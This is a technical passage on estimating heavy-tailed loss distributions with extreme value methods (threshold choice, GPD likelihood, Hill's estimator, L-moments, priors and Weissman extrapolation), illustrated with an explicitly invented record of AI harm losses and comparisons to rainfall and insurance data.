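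The combined estimate also depends on whether the analyst averages return periods or yearly rates. In the invented example, the return period calculated earlier for a $25 billion loss was 2,500 years with ξ = 1 and 62.5 million years with ξ = 0.5. If two thresholds give these two fits and get equal weight, averaging the return periods gives about 31 million years, while averaging the yearly rates gives a return period of 5,000 years. Averaging the rates is the right way to combine probabilities, but the result comes almost entirely from the heavier tail, and a reader who saw only the 5,000 years wouldn't know that the fits disagreed by a factor of 25,000.

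### More than 40 procedures, and one rainfall record

Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold. They tested most of them on simulated data from a wide range of distributions, mainly by how well the resulting fits estimated the level that one value in a thousand exceeds. No procedure was best in every case, and some often failed to return any threshold.

They suggest a working minimum of about 20 exceedances, whatever the size of the full sample. Estimates from fewer become unreliable, and reaching 20 doesn't make them precise. Clauset and colleagues prefer at least 50 when fitting a pure power law. With 50, their formula gives a standard error of about 14% of the estimated tail index.

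The review also compares the procedures on real data, 3,311 daily rainfall totals above 2 millimetres from the summers of 1878 to 2016 in Padova, Italy. Belzile and Davison used the procedures to estimate the 100-year level, the daily rainfall with a return period of 100 years.

| Group of procedures | Exceedances above the chosen threshold | Estimated ξ | 100-year level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-based, using the GPD | 34 to 663 | 0.07 to 0.24 | 108 to 125 mm |
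| Using Hill's estimator | 1 to 548 | 0.20 to 0.51 | 107 to 348 mm |
| Two related procedures with other estimators | 541 and 665 | 0.25 and 0.21 | 70 and 48 mm |

Likelihood-based procedures choose the GPD parameters that make the observed excesses most probable. Hill's estimator assumes a heavy tail and uses the logarithms of the ratios between the exceedances and the threshold. Some of the results in the table are clearly wrong. One estimate of the level that rain exceeds once a century is 48 millimetres, but the record of 139 summers has 45 days above that. Another is 348 millimetres, which is hard to believe because only one day in the record had more than 117.6 millimetres. One procedure chose a threshold with a single exceedance, which is far fewer than any sensible minimum.

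The likelihood-based results look more reassuring, because thresholds with 34 and 663 exceedances gave almost the same answer. But the 663 exceedances come from the lowest candidate threshold, which several procedures chose. An automatic version of the mean excess plot was one of them, even though its fitted line lay below all the points above 40 millimetres and the plot seemed to straighten only near 50 millimetres.

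The agreement is also about the 100-year level, which is within the range of the data because the record is longer than 100 years. The invented example extrapolates to 500 times the length of its record. Two of the Padova fits, with ξ = 0.07 and ξ = 0.24, differ by only 15% at 100 years, but if we extend them as far as the invented example, their levels are roughly 270 and 640 millimetres.

An AI harm record would be much harder to work with. The invented record has 300 incidents, less than a tenth of the Padova sample, and dollar losses probably have a heavier tail than rainfall. Belzile and Davison found that likelihood estimates get worse once ξ reaches 0.5. They consider a ξ near 1 unrealistic except in certain financial and network applications, but AI losses could well be another exception.

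The choice of threshold also matters more for heavy tails. Belzile and Davison compared each procedure with an "oracle" that always picks the candidate closest to the true answer. The procedures' errors were typically 1.6 to 2 times the oracle's for exponential data, and 2.9 to 4.8 times the oracle's for a distribution with ξ = 1. Among the real datasets in the review, Danish fire insurance losses are probably the most similar to AI losses. The procedures kept between 17 and 1,796 of the 2,167 claims in that dataset.

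### The invented record at three thresholds

Suppose that 17 of the 50 invented losses above $1 million also exceed $3 million, and that 10 exceed $5 million. A pure Pareto tail with ξ = 1 would produce about these numbers. The table compares them with the numbers expected under the earlier lognormal distribution, which makes a $25 billion loss far rarer than the Pareto tail does. The last column gives the approximate 95% confidence interval for ξ if the GPD estimate at that threshold were 1. The interval uses the large-sample standard error, (1 + ξ)/√k, so it is only a rough guide with so few losses.

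| Threshold | Exceedances in the invented record | Exceedances expected under the lognormal | Interval for ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50 | 50 | 0.45 to 1.55 |
| $3 million | 17 | 19 | 0.05 to 1.95 |
| $5 million | 10 | 11 or 12 | −0.24 to 2.24 |

The two distributions differ by about two losses at each of the two higher thresholds, a difference chance could easily produce, and fewer than 20 losses exceed each one. At $5 million, the interval runs from a tail with an upper limit to one far heavier than any in the Padova comparison.

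None of the diagnostics is very informative for this record. In the mean excess plot, the $25 million loss alone would contribute $2 million to the average excess at a threshold of $5 million. If that loss had been $50 million, the average would have been another $2.5 million higher. If ξ really is 1, the true mean excess is infinite, so there is no line for the plot to approach.

If the losses are lognormal, the estimate of ξ in a parameter stability plot should fall as the threshold rises. By the formula used earlier, the shape that approximates the lognormal locally falls from 0.98 at $1 million to 0.74 at $5 million. But even if ξ were exactly 1 throughout, the estimates at those two thresholds would typically differ by nearly 0.6 by chance, which is more than twice the expected fall.

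A test of fit would do no better. With 100 values, Clauset and colleagues could not distinguish a lognormal from a power law. Their lognormal had the same standard deviation on the logarithmic scale, 2, as the one here, and the invented record has only 50 exceedances. Their rule for choosing the threshold would return a number, as would an average over thresholds, but neither would add any information beyond the 50 losses.

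### Fixing the candidates beforehand

Because there is so little to guide the choice of threshold, an analyst who tries many and then picks one can get almost any return period, even without meaning to. It's better to choose a short list of thresholds before looking at the fits and to report the results for all of them.

Before seeing the severities, the analyst can choose candidate thresholds by number of exceedances instead of dollar amount, for example the largest 50, 35 and 20 losses. This keeps every candidate at or above the working minimum of 20 exceedances. All the candidates should also lie above the reporting floor. In the invented record, the highest of these thresholds would be about $2.5 million. Results for $3 million and $5 million could still be reported as a check, with a note that they have too few exceedances to support an estimate.

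For each candidate threshold, the analyst should report its value, the number of exceedances, the estimate of ξ with its confidence interval, and the yearly chance of a $25 billion loss. If those chances differ by a factor of a thousand, readers need to know. Agreement among them is weaker support than it looks, because all three fits include the largest 20 losses.

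## Estimating the tail from a few dozen large incidents

After setting a threshold, the analyst estimates ξ and σ from the k losses above it, usually by maximum likelihood, Hill's estimator or L-moments. These methods can give quite different answers on the same few dozen losses because they make different assumptions about the tail.

### Maximum likelihood

To find the ξ and σ that make the observed excesses y₁ to y_k most probable, the analyst maximizes the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the GPD density at each excess:

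ℓ(ξ, σ) = −k·log σ − (1 + 1/ξ)·Σ log(1 + ξyᵢ/σ).

No formula gives the answer directly, so software has to search for it. Belzile and Davison explain that the software only has to search over one number, the ratio θ = ξ/σ, because for any fixed θ the best ξ is the average of log(1 + θyᵢ).

The likelihood method assumes that the excesses are independent and follow a GPD, but it allows ξ to be positive, negative or zero. It can also handle losses that are rounded or still accumulating, whereas the standard versions of the other two methods require an exact figure for every loss. This is a good reason to make likelihood the main method for AI harm data.

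### Hill's estimator

Hill's estimator is the average logarithm of the ratio between each exceedance and the threshold:

ξ̂ = (1/k)·Σ log(xᵢ/u).

With a threshold of $1 million, a loss of $1.5 million contributes 0.41 to the sum and a loss of $25 million contributes 3.22. Hill's estimate equals the likelihood estimate with θ fixed at 1/u, which means that σ equals ξu. Hill's estimator therefore assumes a pure Pareto tail from the threshold upwards, and only ξ is left to estimate.

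Hill's estimator always gives a positive estimate, even if the tail isn't heavy. Suppose excesses above $1 million are exponential with a mean of $1 million, so the true ξ is 0. The estimate then converges to about 0.60, and more data above the same threshold won't correct it.

*Elemental unbiased estimators for the Generalized Pareto tail* (2013) points out another weakness of Hill's estimate, its dependence on where the severity scale starts. If an analyst adds a $1 million investigation cost to every loss and raises the threshold from $1 million to $2 million, the excesses don't change, and neither does the likelihood estimate. But a loss that was four times the threshold is now only 2.5 times as large, so Hill's estimate falls.

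### L-moments

L-moments are averages that take the rank of each value into account. They are combinations of probability-weighted moments, and for the GPD the two lead to the same kind of estimate. The analyst needs the average excess, m, and the average of the smaller of two excesses picked at random from the record, s. Then

ξ̂ = 2 − m/(m − s) and σ̂ = m(1 − ξ̂).

The method of probability-weighted moments estimates the shape parameter of a generalized Pareto tail from two averages. The first, m, is the mean amount by which losses exceed the threshold. The second, s, is the mean of the smaller of two such excesses drawn at random. The estimate is 2 − m/(m − s). A few huge losses raise m a lot but hardly affect s, so a value of s well below half of m indicates a heavy tail. For an exponential tail, s is half of m and the estimate is 0. If m is $4 million and s is $1 million, the estimate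 is 0.67.

L-moments are popular in hydrology, where records are short. *L-moments for automatic threshold selection in extreme value analysis* (2019) reports that the normal approximation to their errors is often good with as few as 20 observations. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) reports that probability-weighted moments are more precise than maximum likelihood in small samples when ξ is between 0 and 0.4.

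L-moments exist only if ξ is below 1, and heavy loss data may violate this condition. Even then, the formula gives an estimate below 1, because s is positive and so m/(m − s) is always greater than 1. An analyst who relies on L-moments can therefore never find an infinite mean, however heavy the true tail is. Trimmed L-moments, which leave out the most extreme values, avoid this restriction.

Simulations are of limited help in choosing between methods. *permApprox* (2026) compared seven estimators on samples from exact GPDs. Likelihood was less accurate than the best alternatives with 50 or fewer observations, and about as accurate as at least one of them with 250. But the largest ξ in the comparison was 0.6. *On fitting the Lomax distribution* (Nombebe, Allison and colleagues, 2022) studied GPDs with positive ξ and found that no estimator was best in every case.

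### How many exceedances are enough

In large samples, the standard error of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k for the maximum likelihood estimator and ξ/√k for Hill's estimator. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. The table shows the intervals for an estimated ξ of 0.8.

| Exceedances | Likelihood | Hill's estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.79 (0.01 to 1.59) | ±0.35 (0.45 to 1.15) |
| 50 | ±0.50 (0.30 to 1.30) | ±0.22 (0.58 to 1.02) |
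| 200 | ±0.25 (0.55 to 1.05) | ±0.11 (0.69 to 0.91) |
| 1,245 | ±0.10 (0.70 to 0.90) | ±0.04 (0.76 to 0.84) |

With 20 or 50 exceedances, the likelihood interval includes values of ξ both below and above 1, so the analyst can't tell whether the mean is finite or infinite. With 20, even a nearly exponential tail is possible. With 200, the interval still reaches slightly past 1, and it takes about 312 exceedances to bring the upper end below 1. At the invented record's rate of ten exceedances a year, that would take 31 years, and narrowing the interval to ±0.10 would take about 125. AI systems would change so much in that time that the losses could hardly come from a single distribution.

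Hill's estimator is more precise because it assumes a pure Pareto tail. Under that assumption, 62 exceedances would be enough to rule out an infinite mean. But the losses in the exponential example above don't have a Pareto tail, and 50 of them would typically give a narrow interval for the shape parameter, about 0.43 to 0.76, that excludes the true value of 0.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how misleading a small sample can be. Zhou fitted GPDs to toxicity scores for a language model's output, with and without random noise in the model's input. With 100 exceedances in each condition, the estimates of ξ were 0.97 with noise and 0.69 without, and both fits passed a goodness-of-fit test. With 15 times as much data, the estimates were 0.92 and 0.91. The larger sample had removed the random error but not the error in the GPD model. Zhou concluded that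 even the new estimates were artifacts, because the toxicity score can't exceed 1.

Comparing two records takes more data than estimating ξ from one. An analyst might want to know whether misuse losses have a heavier tail than accident losses. Each record would need about 1,270 exceedances, by Zhou's formula, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 in ξ if ξ is near 0.8.

### Bias and lopsided intervals

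The standard errors above are for large samples, and a few dozen losses are too few. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, simulated 13,000 samples of 20 to 50 values each from GPDs, so the GPD was exactly the right model to fit. The likelihood estimates of ξ tended to be too low, and large errors were more often downward than upward. The estimates of σ tended to be too high, which partly compensated, but far enough into the tail the fits still underestimated the size of extreme events.

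Heavy tails also make estimation harder. In Belzile and Davison's 2026 threshold review, likelihood estimates worsened once the shape parameter ξ reached 0.5, even though each fit had 40 to 400 exceedances. An analyst of AI harms would have few exceedances and would extrapolate much further than the review did.

A symmetric interval is a poor match for lopsided errors. The usual alternative is a profile-likelihood interval, which the analyst can build in three steps:

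1. Fix ξ at a trial value and find the σ that makes the data most probable.
2. Record the log-likelihood for that pair, and repeat for other values of ξ.
3. Keep every ξ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. These values form the 95% interval.

A profile interval can extend further on one side of the estimate than on the other, and the analyst can build one directly for a return period or for the size of a rare event. Belzile and Davison (2020) did this for daily rainfall at an airport in Maiquetía, Venezuela, using 142 exceedances of 27 millimetres. They estimated the median of the largest daily total in 50 years at 148 millimetres, with a profile interval of 109 to 247. The upper end is 99 millimetres above the estimate and the lower end is 39 below it, so a symmetric interval would have missed much of the risk of a higher total.

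Profile intervals remove only part of the small-sample bias. A further correction shifted the Maiquetía interval upward, to 120–261 millimetres. In the paper's simulations, such corrections made the intervals wider and their error rates more accurate, but they needed slightly larger samples to work well.

### The pull of the largest event

A simple check is to refit the model after deleting the largest loss, and again after doubling it. The table shows the results for the invented record, assuming that the likelihood fit to the original record is the pure Pareto tail with ξ = 1, that the other losses are spread out as they typically would be under such a tail, and that m is $3 million and s is $1 million. The likelihood figures are approximate. The last row multiplies the largest loss by ten because the choice of attribution rule can change it by that much.

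| Largest loss | ξ, Hill | ξ, likelihood | ξ, L-moments | Return period of a $25 billion loss, by likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million, as recorded | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2,500 years |
| Deleted | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.43 | about 5,200 years |
| Doubled to $50 million | 1.01 | 1.05 | 0.60 | about 1,700 years |
| Raised to $250 million | 1.05 | 1.16 | 0.85 | about 750 years |

Hill's estimate changes least because it uses logarithms and ties σ to ξ. The L-moment estimate changes most because a single loss can dominate the average excess. Even before the change, it is only half the likelihood estimate from the same data.

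A single entry changes the likelihood estimate of ξ by less than its standard error of 0.28, but the return period ranges from about 750 to 5,200 years depending on that entry. With 20 exceedances instead of 50, the entry would have roughly 2.5 times as much effect on ξ.

Tail index estimates from real losses can also vary greatly with how many of the largest events are left out. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023) found this in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, which analyzed 3,792 cyber events. They left out the largest partly because some huge reported sums may never become actual losses. Depending on the method, insurance premiums ranged from affordable to so high that the risk was effectively uninsurable.

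Trimming is useful as a check, but it's a bad default for a question about catastrophes. If the largest loss is genuine, it is the most relevant observation in the record. The analyst should verify its amount and cause with special care, then report the fits with and without it.

A record can also end just before its most informative event. In December 1999, about 911 millimetres of rain fell near Maiquetía in three days, causing landslides and debris flows that killed an estimated 30,000 people. An earlier analysis that Belzile and Davison cite had fitted yearly maximum rainfall up to 1998. That fit gave a return period of about 18 million years for such an event, though more sophisticated models gave much more reasonable estimates. Refitting without the largest event in a record shows how much the fit depends on that event, but it can't show how a larger event that hasn't happened yet would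 change the fit.

### When the fitting algorithm fails

Software that fits the GPD by maximum likelihood sometimes returns an error or an absurd estimate. For shapes below −1, the likelihood has no maximum because it grows without bound as the tail's upper limit approaches the largest loss. The software therefore has to search for a local maximum, and in a small sample there may not be one.

Heavy-tailed records are less prone to this. Belzile and Davison cite a result that the likelihood has a proper peak at a positive ξ if the standard deviation of the excesses is larger than their mean. A few very large losses usually meet this condition. However, the fit may still fail if the analyst deletes the largest loss or uses a bootstrap, since a resample of 50 losses leaves out the largest one about 36% of the time.

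If a fit fails, the analyst should try other starting values and plot the likelihood to see whether it has a peak. The analyst should also report how many bootstrap fits failed, since the failures aren't a random subset. Dropping fits because they look implausible is even riskier. *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (2026) removed the 6.7% of weather stations where the estimated shape was 0.5 or more, or −0.5 or less, as unstable or unrealistic. That may be sensible for snow, but the same rule applied to AI losses would remove most of the heavy-tailed results the analyst wants to study.

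### Priors and penalties on ξ

If the data can't determine the shape parameter ξ precisely, the analyst can add outside information through a prior or a penalty. A prior is a probability distribution for ξ that the analyst chooses before seeing the data. A penalty similarly multiplies the likelihood by a factor that disfavors some values of ξ. Both make the estimate steadier. In the snow study, an informative prior substantially reduced the uncertainty about ξ, whose estimates are unstable in short records.

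Coles and Dixon proposed a well-known penalty in *Likelihood-based inference for extreme value model* (2000). They argued that L-moments had done better than likelihood in small samples because L-moments assume a finite mean, and they gave likelihood similar information. In its standard form, the penalty has no effect when ξ is zero or negative. Between 0 and 1, it multiplies the likelihood by

exp(−ξ/(1 − ξ)),

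which falls to zero as ξ approaches 1. Values of 1 or more are impossible.

This penalty strongly affects an estimate based on only 50 losses. If the likelihood estimate of the shape is 0.8 and its errors are roughly normal, the penalty lowers the estimate to about 0.52. With a pure Pareto tail and the invented record's ten exceedances a year, this raises the return period of a $25 billion loss from about 31,000 years to about 30 million, even though the losses are the same. The penalty also assumes that the mean is finite, so an analyst who uses it can't report a finite mean as a finding.

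Martins and Stedinger developed an even stricter prior for floods, which limits ξ to values between −0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.12. Even a normal prior with the same mean and standard deviation but no limits would pull the estimate of 0.8 down to about 0.23, because the prior would carry more than four times the weight of the 50 losses. Experience with rivers can justify such a prior for floods, but it isn't evidence about losses from AI.

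An analyst of AI harms would need a prior based on something more comparable, such as losses from cyberattacks. For example, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, found a finite mean for losses in cyber complaints to the French gendarmerie. But the analyst would have to defend the comparison, including the assumption that the worst AI harms are no more extreme relative to ordinary AI harms than the worst cyberattacks are relative to ordinary cyberattacks.

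A prior is easy to overlook because software makes it easy to add. For example, the R function documented in *evm function* accepts a penalty or a Gaussian prior as an option. The analyst should report the estimate with and without the prior, and give the prior's weight as an equivalent number of exceedances. When ξ is near 0.8, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.25 has about the same weight as 52 exceedances, slightly more than the invented record has in its whole tail.

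## Calculating the error beyond the largest recorded harm

An error in ξ that has little effect on estimates at $25 million can have a very large effect at $25 billion. The simplest way to see how fast the error grows is to assume at first that losses above $1 million follow a pure Pareto tail, so that ξ is the only unknown. Most of the earlier calculations with the invented record used ξ = 1 for round numbers. Suppose instead that Hill's estimate from the 50 exceedances is 0.8, with a 95% interval of 0.58 to 1.02. The largest of 50 losses from such a tail would typically be about $23 million, so the recorded maximum of $25 million is unremarkable.

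### Weissman's formula

In a pure Pareto tail, losses c times as large are c^(1/ξ) times as rare. Equivalently, a loss that is c times as rare is c^ξ times as large. Of the n events in the record, a share k/n exceeds the threshold u. Now take a much smaller probability p and ask what severity a single event exceeds with that probability. Exceeding it is k/(np) times as rare as exceeding the threshold, so the severity is

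x = u·(k/(np))^ξ.

Weissman published this formula in 1978. *A refined Weissman estimator for extreme quantiles* (Allouche, El Methni and Girard, 2022) calls k/(np) the extrapolation factor. The product np is the expected number of events above x in a record of n events. If np is well above 1, the record probably contains several such events, and there is little need to extrapolate.

The formula works well over short distances. To study how college education affects very high wages, Deuber, Li and colleagues developed a version of it in *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2023). They simulated samples of 1,000 values from a heavy-tailed distribution with ξ = 1/3 and estimated increasingly rare levels. Estimates read directly off the sample were strongly biased once np fell below 1, while the extrapolated estimates stayed close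 to the true values on average.

Taking logarithms shows how the error behaves:

ln x = ln u + ξ·ln(k/(np)).

Any error in ξ is multiplied by the logarithm of the extrapolation factor to give the error in the logarithm of the loss. The dollar estimate is therefore wrong by a factor that grows as a power of the extrapolation factor, with the error in ξ as the exponent.

The number of exceedances is also uncertain. A count of 50 has a margin of about 28% either way, which shifts the return period by roughly the same percentage at every distance. Deuber and colleagues prove that in large samples only the error in ξ matters for a distant target.

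### From $25 million to $25 billion

To find the return period of a $25 billion loss, the analyst uses the same relationship in the other direction:

1. Divide the loss by the threshold. $25 billion is 25,000 times $1 million.
2. Raise the result to the power 1/ξ, which is 1.25. This gives about 314,000, so one exceedance in 314,000 is larger than $25 billion. This number is also the extrapolation factor.
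3. Divide by the ten exceedances a year. The return period is about 31,000 years.

Before rounding, the interval for ξ runs from 0.578 to 1.022. At the upper end, 1/ξ is 0.979, one exceedance in about 20,000 is larger than $25 billion, and the return period is about 2,000 years. At the lower end, 1/ξ is 1.729, the proportion is one in 40 million, and the return period is about 4 million years.

The table repeats the calculation for smaller losses. The last column is used below.

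| Loss | Return period with ξ = 0.8 | Range over the interval for ξ | ln(k/(np))/√k |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 5.6 years | 2.3 to 26 years | 0.6 |
| $250 million | 99 years | 22 to 1,400 years | 1.0 |
| $2.5 billion | 1,800 years | 210 to 75,000 years | 1.4 |
| $25 billion | 31,000 years | 2,000 to 4 million years | 1.8 |

For a $25 million loss, the longest return period in the range is 11 times the shortest. This ratio grows by a factor of about 5.6 with each tenfold increase in the loss, reaching 2,000 at $25 billion. For a fixed return period of 31,000 years, the estimated loss ranges from $1.5 billion to about $410 billion.

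These ranges are approximate because the interval for ξ relies on a normal approximation. For a pure Pareto tail with a known threshold, the exact interval is 0.62 to 1.08, which puts the return period of a $25 billion loss between 1,200 years and 1.3 million years. Although the two intervals for ξ are almost the same, their upper limits on the return period differ by a factor of three.

The pure Pareto assumption also removes a lot of uncertainty. Fitting a GPD by maximum likelihood, with σ left free, raises the standard error of the log return period from about 1.8 to about 3.5, so one standard error is a factor of about 30 instead of 6.

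### How far the theory reaches

A theorem in de Haan and Ferreira's 2006 textbook, which Allouche and colleagues extend, gives the conditions under which Weissman's formula becomes accurate as the record grows. One of them is that

ln(k/(np))/√k

must approach zero. The numerator measures how far the analyst extrapolates, and the denominator measures how much data there is in the tail. *High-Dimensional Extreme Quantile Regression* (2024) gives the same ratio as the rate at which the relative error shrinks in the standard setting. Deuber and colleagues, who need an equivalent condition, interpret it as a limit on how far the extrapolation can be pushed.

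For the $25 billion loss, the logarithm of the extrapolation factor is 12.7 and the square root of 50 is 7.1, so the ratio is 1.8. The theorem gives no cutoff for how small the ratio must be, because it describes what happens as the record grows without limit, but 1.8 is clearly too large for its normal approximation. The approximation gives the estimated loss a relative standard error of ξ times the ratio, or about 143%. A 95% interval around $25 billion would then run from minus $45 billion to $95 billion, but a loss can't be negative. The ranges given earlier avoid this problem because they use the logarithm of the loss. They are valid for any ratio if the tail is exactly Pareto, but they are very wide.

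Published tests of the method cover much shorter extrapolations. In the simulations by Deuber and colleagues, the ratio never exceeded about 0.5, and the 90% confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as intended. Their most distant target was a level that a sample would exceed 0.6 times on average, compared with 0.00016 times for the $25 billion loss.

Heavy tails make even short extrapolations difficult. Allouche and colleagues used samples of 500 values to test eight estimators of the levels exceeded, on average, once in 500 or once in 1,000 observations. For two of their seven families of distributions, they left out ξ = 1 because every estimator had failed in trial runs, with a relative mean-squared error of 1 or more. The interval for ξ from the invented record includes 1, and the target there is thousands of times rarer than the targets in their study.

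The Dutch government relied on extrapolation to set the height of its sea defenses. *Natural Disasters* (de Haan, 2012) reports that after a flood killed about 2,000 people in 1953, the government decided to build the dikes high enough to reduce the chance of a flood to 1 in 10,000 a year, although it had only about 100 years of observations. The target return period was therefore about 100 times the length of the record, compared with about 6,300 times in the invented example.

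The estimated size of a rarer event depends on the shape of the tail as well as on how far the fit is extrapolated. An event 100 times as rare is larger by only 4.6σ if ξ is near zero, as in an exponential tail, but is 40 times as large if ξ is 0.8.

### When the shape changes further out

So far the tail has been exactly Pareto. Drees (2011), in *Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks*, warns against treating even the more flexible GPD as the true model above a threshold, since it is almost always only an approximation. For many heavy tails, a more realistic description is

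P(X > x) = C·x^(−1/ξ)·(1 + D·x^(−β) + smaller terms),

where C, D and β are constants and β is positive. Far enough out, the bracket is close to 1 and the tail is effectively Pareto. Closer in, the bracket still changes with x and so affects the estimate of ξ. The resulting error is called second-order bias. According to the lecture notes *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator*, the bias of Hill's estimator is proportional to D·u^(−β). A higher threshold reduces it but leaves fewer losses. If β is very small, the combined error from bias and chance falls extremely slowly as the record grows, even with the best possible threshold.

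For example, suppose the excesses above $1 million follow a GPD with ξ = 0.5 and σ = $1.06 million. Hill's estimate would then average 0.80 at a threshold of $1 million, the same as in the invented record, but 0.57 at $5 million and 0.54 at $10 million. The true return period of a $25 billion loss would be about 14 million years, but an analyst who used the estimate of 0.80 would report 31,000 years. A record of 50 exceedances would contain only about two losses above $10 million, too few to reveal the mistake.

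In this example, a likelihood fit of the GPD would largely avoid the bias because the GPD is the correct model. The lecture notes show that the leading bias of the likelihood estimate disappears when β is 1, as it is here, but some bias remains for other values of β.

At any finite threshold, the GPD that best describes the tail may have a different shape from the one in the limit theorem. This GPD is called the penultimate approximation, and Belzile and Davison explain that the second-order theory measures the difference between the two shapes. For example, a GPD that fits the lognormal distribution well at moderate severities can be far off at higher ones. Belzile and Davison therefore advise weighing a good fit to the available data against the quality of extrapolation, especially to much higher levels.

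They also found a sign of this bias in the Padova rainfall record. As they included more exceedances, the 100-year level from Hill's estimate and Weissman's formula rose steadily, whereas the levels from GPD likelihood fits stayed roughly constant even though the estimates of ξ varied.

Second-order bias can be corrected in principle. Allouche and colleagues use fewer losses to estimate ξ than to set the starting level, choosing the number so that two sources of bias cancel. Their method outperformed competing methods in many of their simulations, particularly where the bias was large. It requires an estimate of the second-order parameter ρ, a negative number that is closer to zero when the tail approaches its limiting form more slowly. With ρ = −1, their formula would use 7 of the 50 invented exceedances to estimate ξ, and with ρ = −0.5 it would use 2. Belzile and Davison call the second-order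 functions extremely difficult to estimate and doubt that analysts can exploit them.

### Extrapolation as a straight line

In *Asymptotic behavior of the extrapolation error associated with the estimation of extreme quantiles*, Clément Albert, Anne Dutfoy and Stéphane Girard study this part of the error separately from the error caused by having a small sample. They interpret it as the remainder of a first-order Taylor expansion, which is the gap between a curve and its tangent. On a chart of the logarithm of severity against the logarithm of rarity, a pure Pareto tail is a straight line with slope ξ. Weissman's formula extends the line that fits near the threshold, so its error depends on how far the true curve bends away from that line. A bend can be too slight to see over the range of the data and still produce a large error further out.

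The work grew out of a practical problem at the French electricity company EDF, which has to design structures to withstand floods and storms with return periods of 100 or 1,000 years. Albert, Dutfoy and Girard (2017), in *Etude de l'erreur relative d'approximation des quantiles extrêmes*, considered distributions with a limiting shape of zero and asked when the relative error of an extrapolated level disappears as the data increase. They found three groups:

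- For some distributions, including the exponential, the error disappears even for very distant targets.
- For others, including the normal, it disappears only if the target stays relatively close to the range of the data.
- For the last group, which includes the lognormal, the target must stay closer still.

An analyst doesn't know which group the data come from, and the lognormal is one of the most plausible models for losses. *Extrapolation limits of extreme-value methods for return-levels estimation*, also from the research at EDF, turns the theory into a practical rule. The analyst chooses a maximum acceptable error, and the method estimates how far the fit can be extrapolated without exceeding it. For the flow of the Rhône, that distance was very limited. The rule applies only to tails with a limiting shape of zero, so it doesn't directly give a distance for a heavy tail. An analyst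 of AI harms could still ask how far a fit can be extrapolated within an acceptable error before calculating any return period.

De Valk (2016), in *Approximation of high quantiles from intermediate quantiles*, notes that the limit theorem alone is of limited value for targets far beyond the data. If ξ is positive, the theorem still weakly guarantees that the error in the logarithm of the severity becomes small compared with the logarithmic distance extrapolated. That error can still be large in dollars. An error of 10% of the logarithmic distance from $1 million to $25 billion makes the estimate wrong by a factor of 2.8. De Valk shows that even this weak guarantee fails for the lognormal.

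He proposes a wider family of tails that includes both the Pareto and the lognormal, and gives conditions under which it can be extrapolated much further. The family has an extra parameter, equal to 1 for a Pareto tail and 1/2 for a lognormal. An analyst with 50 exceedances would have to estimate that parameter from the same losses, and the extrapolated result would depend largely on that estimate.

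### Four curves that agree up to $25 million

The next table compares four models that an analyst might reasonably fit to the invented record. Each gives 50 losses above $1 million in five years. The first is the pure Pareto tail with ξ = 0.8, and the second is the GPD with ξ = 0.5 from the example above. The third multiplies the pure Pareto tail by exp(−(x − u)/c), with c = $250 million, so it falls off exponentially at severities around ten times the largest recorded loss. The fourth is a lognormal for which Hill's estimate would also average 0.8. The natural logarithm of its losses has a standard deviation of 1.5, compared with 2 for the lognormal used earlier.

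| | Pure Pareto | GPD with ξ = 0.5 | Pareto with cutoff | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected losses above $3 million | 12.7 | 13.3 | 12.6 | 13.4 |
| Expected losses above $5 million | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Expected losses above $10 million | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Expected losses above $25 million | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Return period of $250 million | 99 years | 1,400 years | 270 years | 9,400 years |
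| Return period of $2.5 billion | 1,800 years | 140,000 years | 39 million years | 48 million years |
| Return period of $25 billion | 31,000 years | 14 million years | about 10^48 years | 2.4 trillion years |

Within the recorded range, the numbers of losses expected under the models never differ by more than about three, and from $3 million upwards they differ by no more than about one. At $25 billion, the risk is small but real under the pure Pareto tail, while the event is practically impossible under the cutoff and the lognormal. The range of 2,000 to 4 million years calculated earlier doesn't include any of the other three answers, because it covers only the uncertainty about ξ within the pure Pareto model.

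With 50 losses, goodness-of-fit tests can't reliably distinguish these models. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the pure Pareto curve is about 0.05 for either the lognormal or the GPD, and only 0.002 for the Pareto with a cutoff. When the analyst has estimated ξ from the same 50 losses, a test at the 5% level rejects the Pareto model only if the data lie more than about 0.15 from the fitted curve. Bringing that distance down to 0.05 would take nearly 500 exceedances. The lognormal and GPD curves are also farthest from the Pareto curve near $1.5 million, so even a test that distinguished them would mostly detect differences among the smallest exceedances.

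Comparing the likelihoods of two models directly is more sensitive, but still not enough to tell these models apart reliably. If the pure Pareto tail were correct, 50 losses would on average favor it over the lognormal or the GPD by a likelihood ratio of about 3 to 1, and over the Pareto with a cutoff by only 1.2 to 1, so a single record of 50 losses could easily favor the wrong model.

The lognormal is particularly hard to rule out if the analyst fits it only to the exceedances. With a very large standard deviation and a very small typical loss, its tail can match a pure Pareto tail as closely as desired over the observed range. Data that look heavy-tailed therefore can't exclude every lognormal. The smaller incidents can help rule some out if they follow the same distribution as the exceedances, but Drees doubts that they usually do, since ordinary and very large losses may arise in different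 ways.

The analyst also cannot simply estimate where the tail stops. *Parameter Estimation for the Truncated Pareto Distribution* derives maximum likelihood estimates for a Pareto tail with a sharp upper limit. For a given ξ, the likelihood is highest at the lowest limit the data allow, which is the largest observation. In the invented record, the estimated limit would be $25 million only because no larger loss has happened yet.

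### With a hundred times as many losses

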